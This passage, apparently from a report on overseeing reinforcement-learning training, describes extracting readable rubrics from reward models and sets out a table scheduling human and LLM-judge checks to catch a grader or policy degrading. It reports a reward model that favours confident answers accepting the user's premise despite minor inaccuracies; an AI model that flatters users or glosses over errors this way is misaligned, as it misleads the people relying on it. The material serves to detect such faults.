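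Researchers can also look for faults by examining the reward model before training begins. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that searches for a written rubric that leads an LLM judge to make the same choices as a reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users, the rubric placed a high value on concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and favoured a confident tone and answers that accept the user's premise. Rubrics for this reward model matched about 76% of its choices, so they can miss preferences that matter. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether editing such a rubric and training on it would reliably produce a better policy.

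### A schedule of checks

The table combines these methods into a schedule for one training run. "Tested" means that researchers have tried the step in an experiment, and "reasonable" means that it follows from theory or related results.

| When | What the team does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Has three or more people judge the same 100 or so pairs, and tests whether an LLM judge can stand in for them | Tested on existing datasets, but not during a training run |
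| Before training | Turns the reward model into a readable rubric and looks for unwanted preferences | Tested as a way to find preferences; reasonable as a way to improve a policy |
| Before training | Fine-tunes the grader on several thousand written critiques | Tested, with a model as the expert |
| Every 50 updates | Has experts score 100 fresh outputs and stops if the average falls | Tested, with a model as the expert and rubric-based graders |
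| Every 50 updates | Also compares the average with the best earlier checkpoint | Reasonable |
| After a fall | Collects critiques of the current outputs and updates the grader | Tested; fine-tuning worked much better than new instructions |
| After a fall | Resumes from the last good checkpoint | Reasonable; restarting from the beginning with a later grader worked for stories |
| At important checkpoints | Has the LLM judge compare thousands of pairs and people a few hundred random ones, then combines the results | Proved mathematically and tested on benchmarks; reasonable as a guide to training |
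| Throughout | Has people read outputs on which graders disagree, and keeps these out of any estimated rate | Reasonable for finding faults; choosing rubric examples this way didn't help |
| At the end | Has people who took no part in the earlier checks compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model and an old baseline, on unused prompts | Reasonable |

The regular checks are practical for some kinds of work. A run of 500 updates needs ten checks of 100 outputs each. If each output takes 15 minutes to judge, ten experts could finish a check in two and a half hours. The medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues took about four hours for 50 updates, so pausing for every check would lengthen a run like that by more than half. If each output takes an hour to judge, the same experts would need more than a working day for each check.

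A team that can't afford this could check less often and add a check when an easily measured signal changes, such as the self-internalization gap ceasing to shrink. It could also use an LLM judge that has passed the replacement test for some of the regular checks. The final comparison is the worst place to save money, because it is the only one whose verdicts haven't influenced the grader or the choice of checkpoint.
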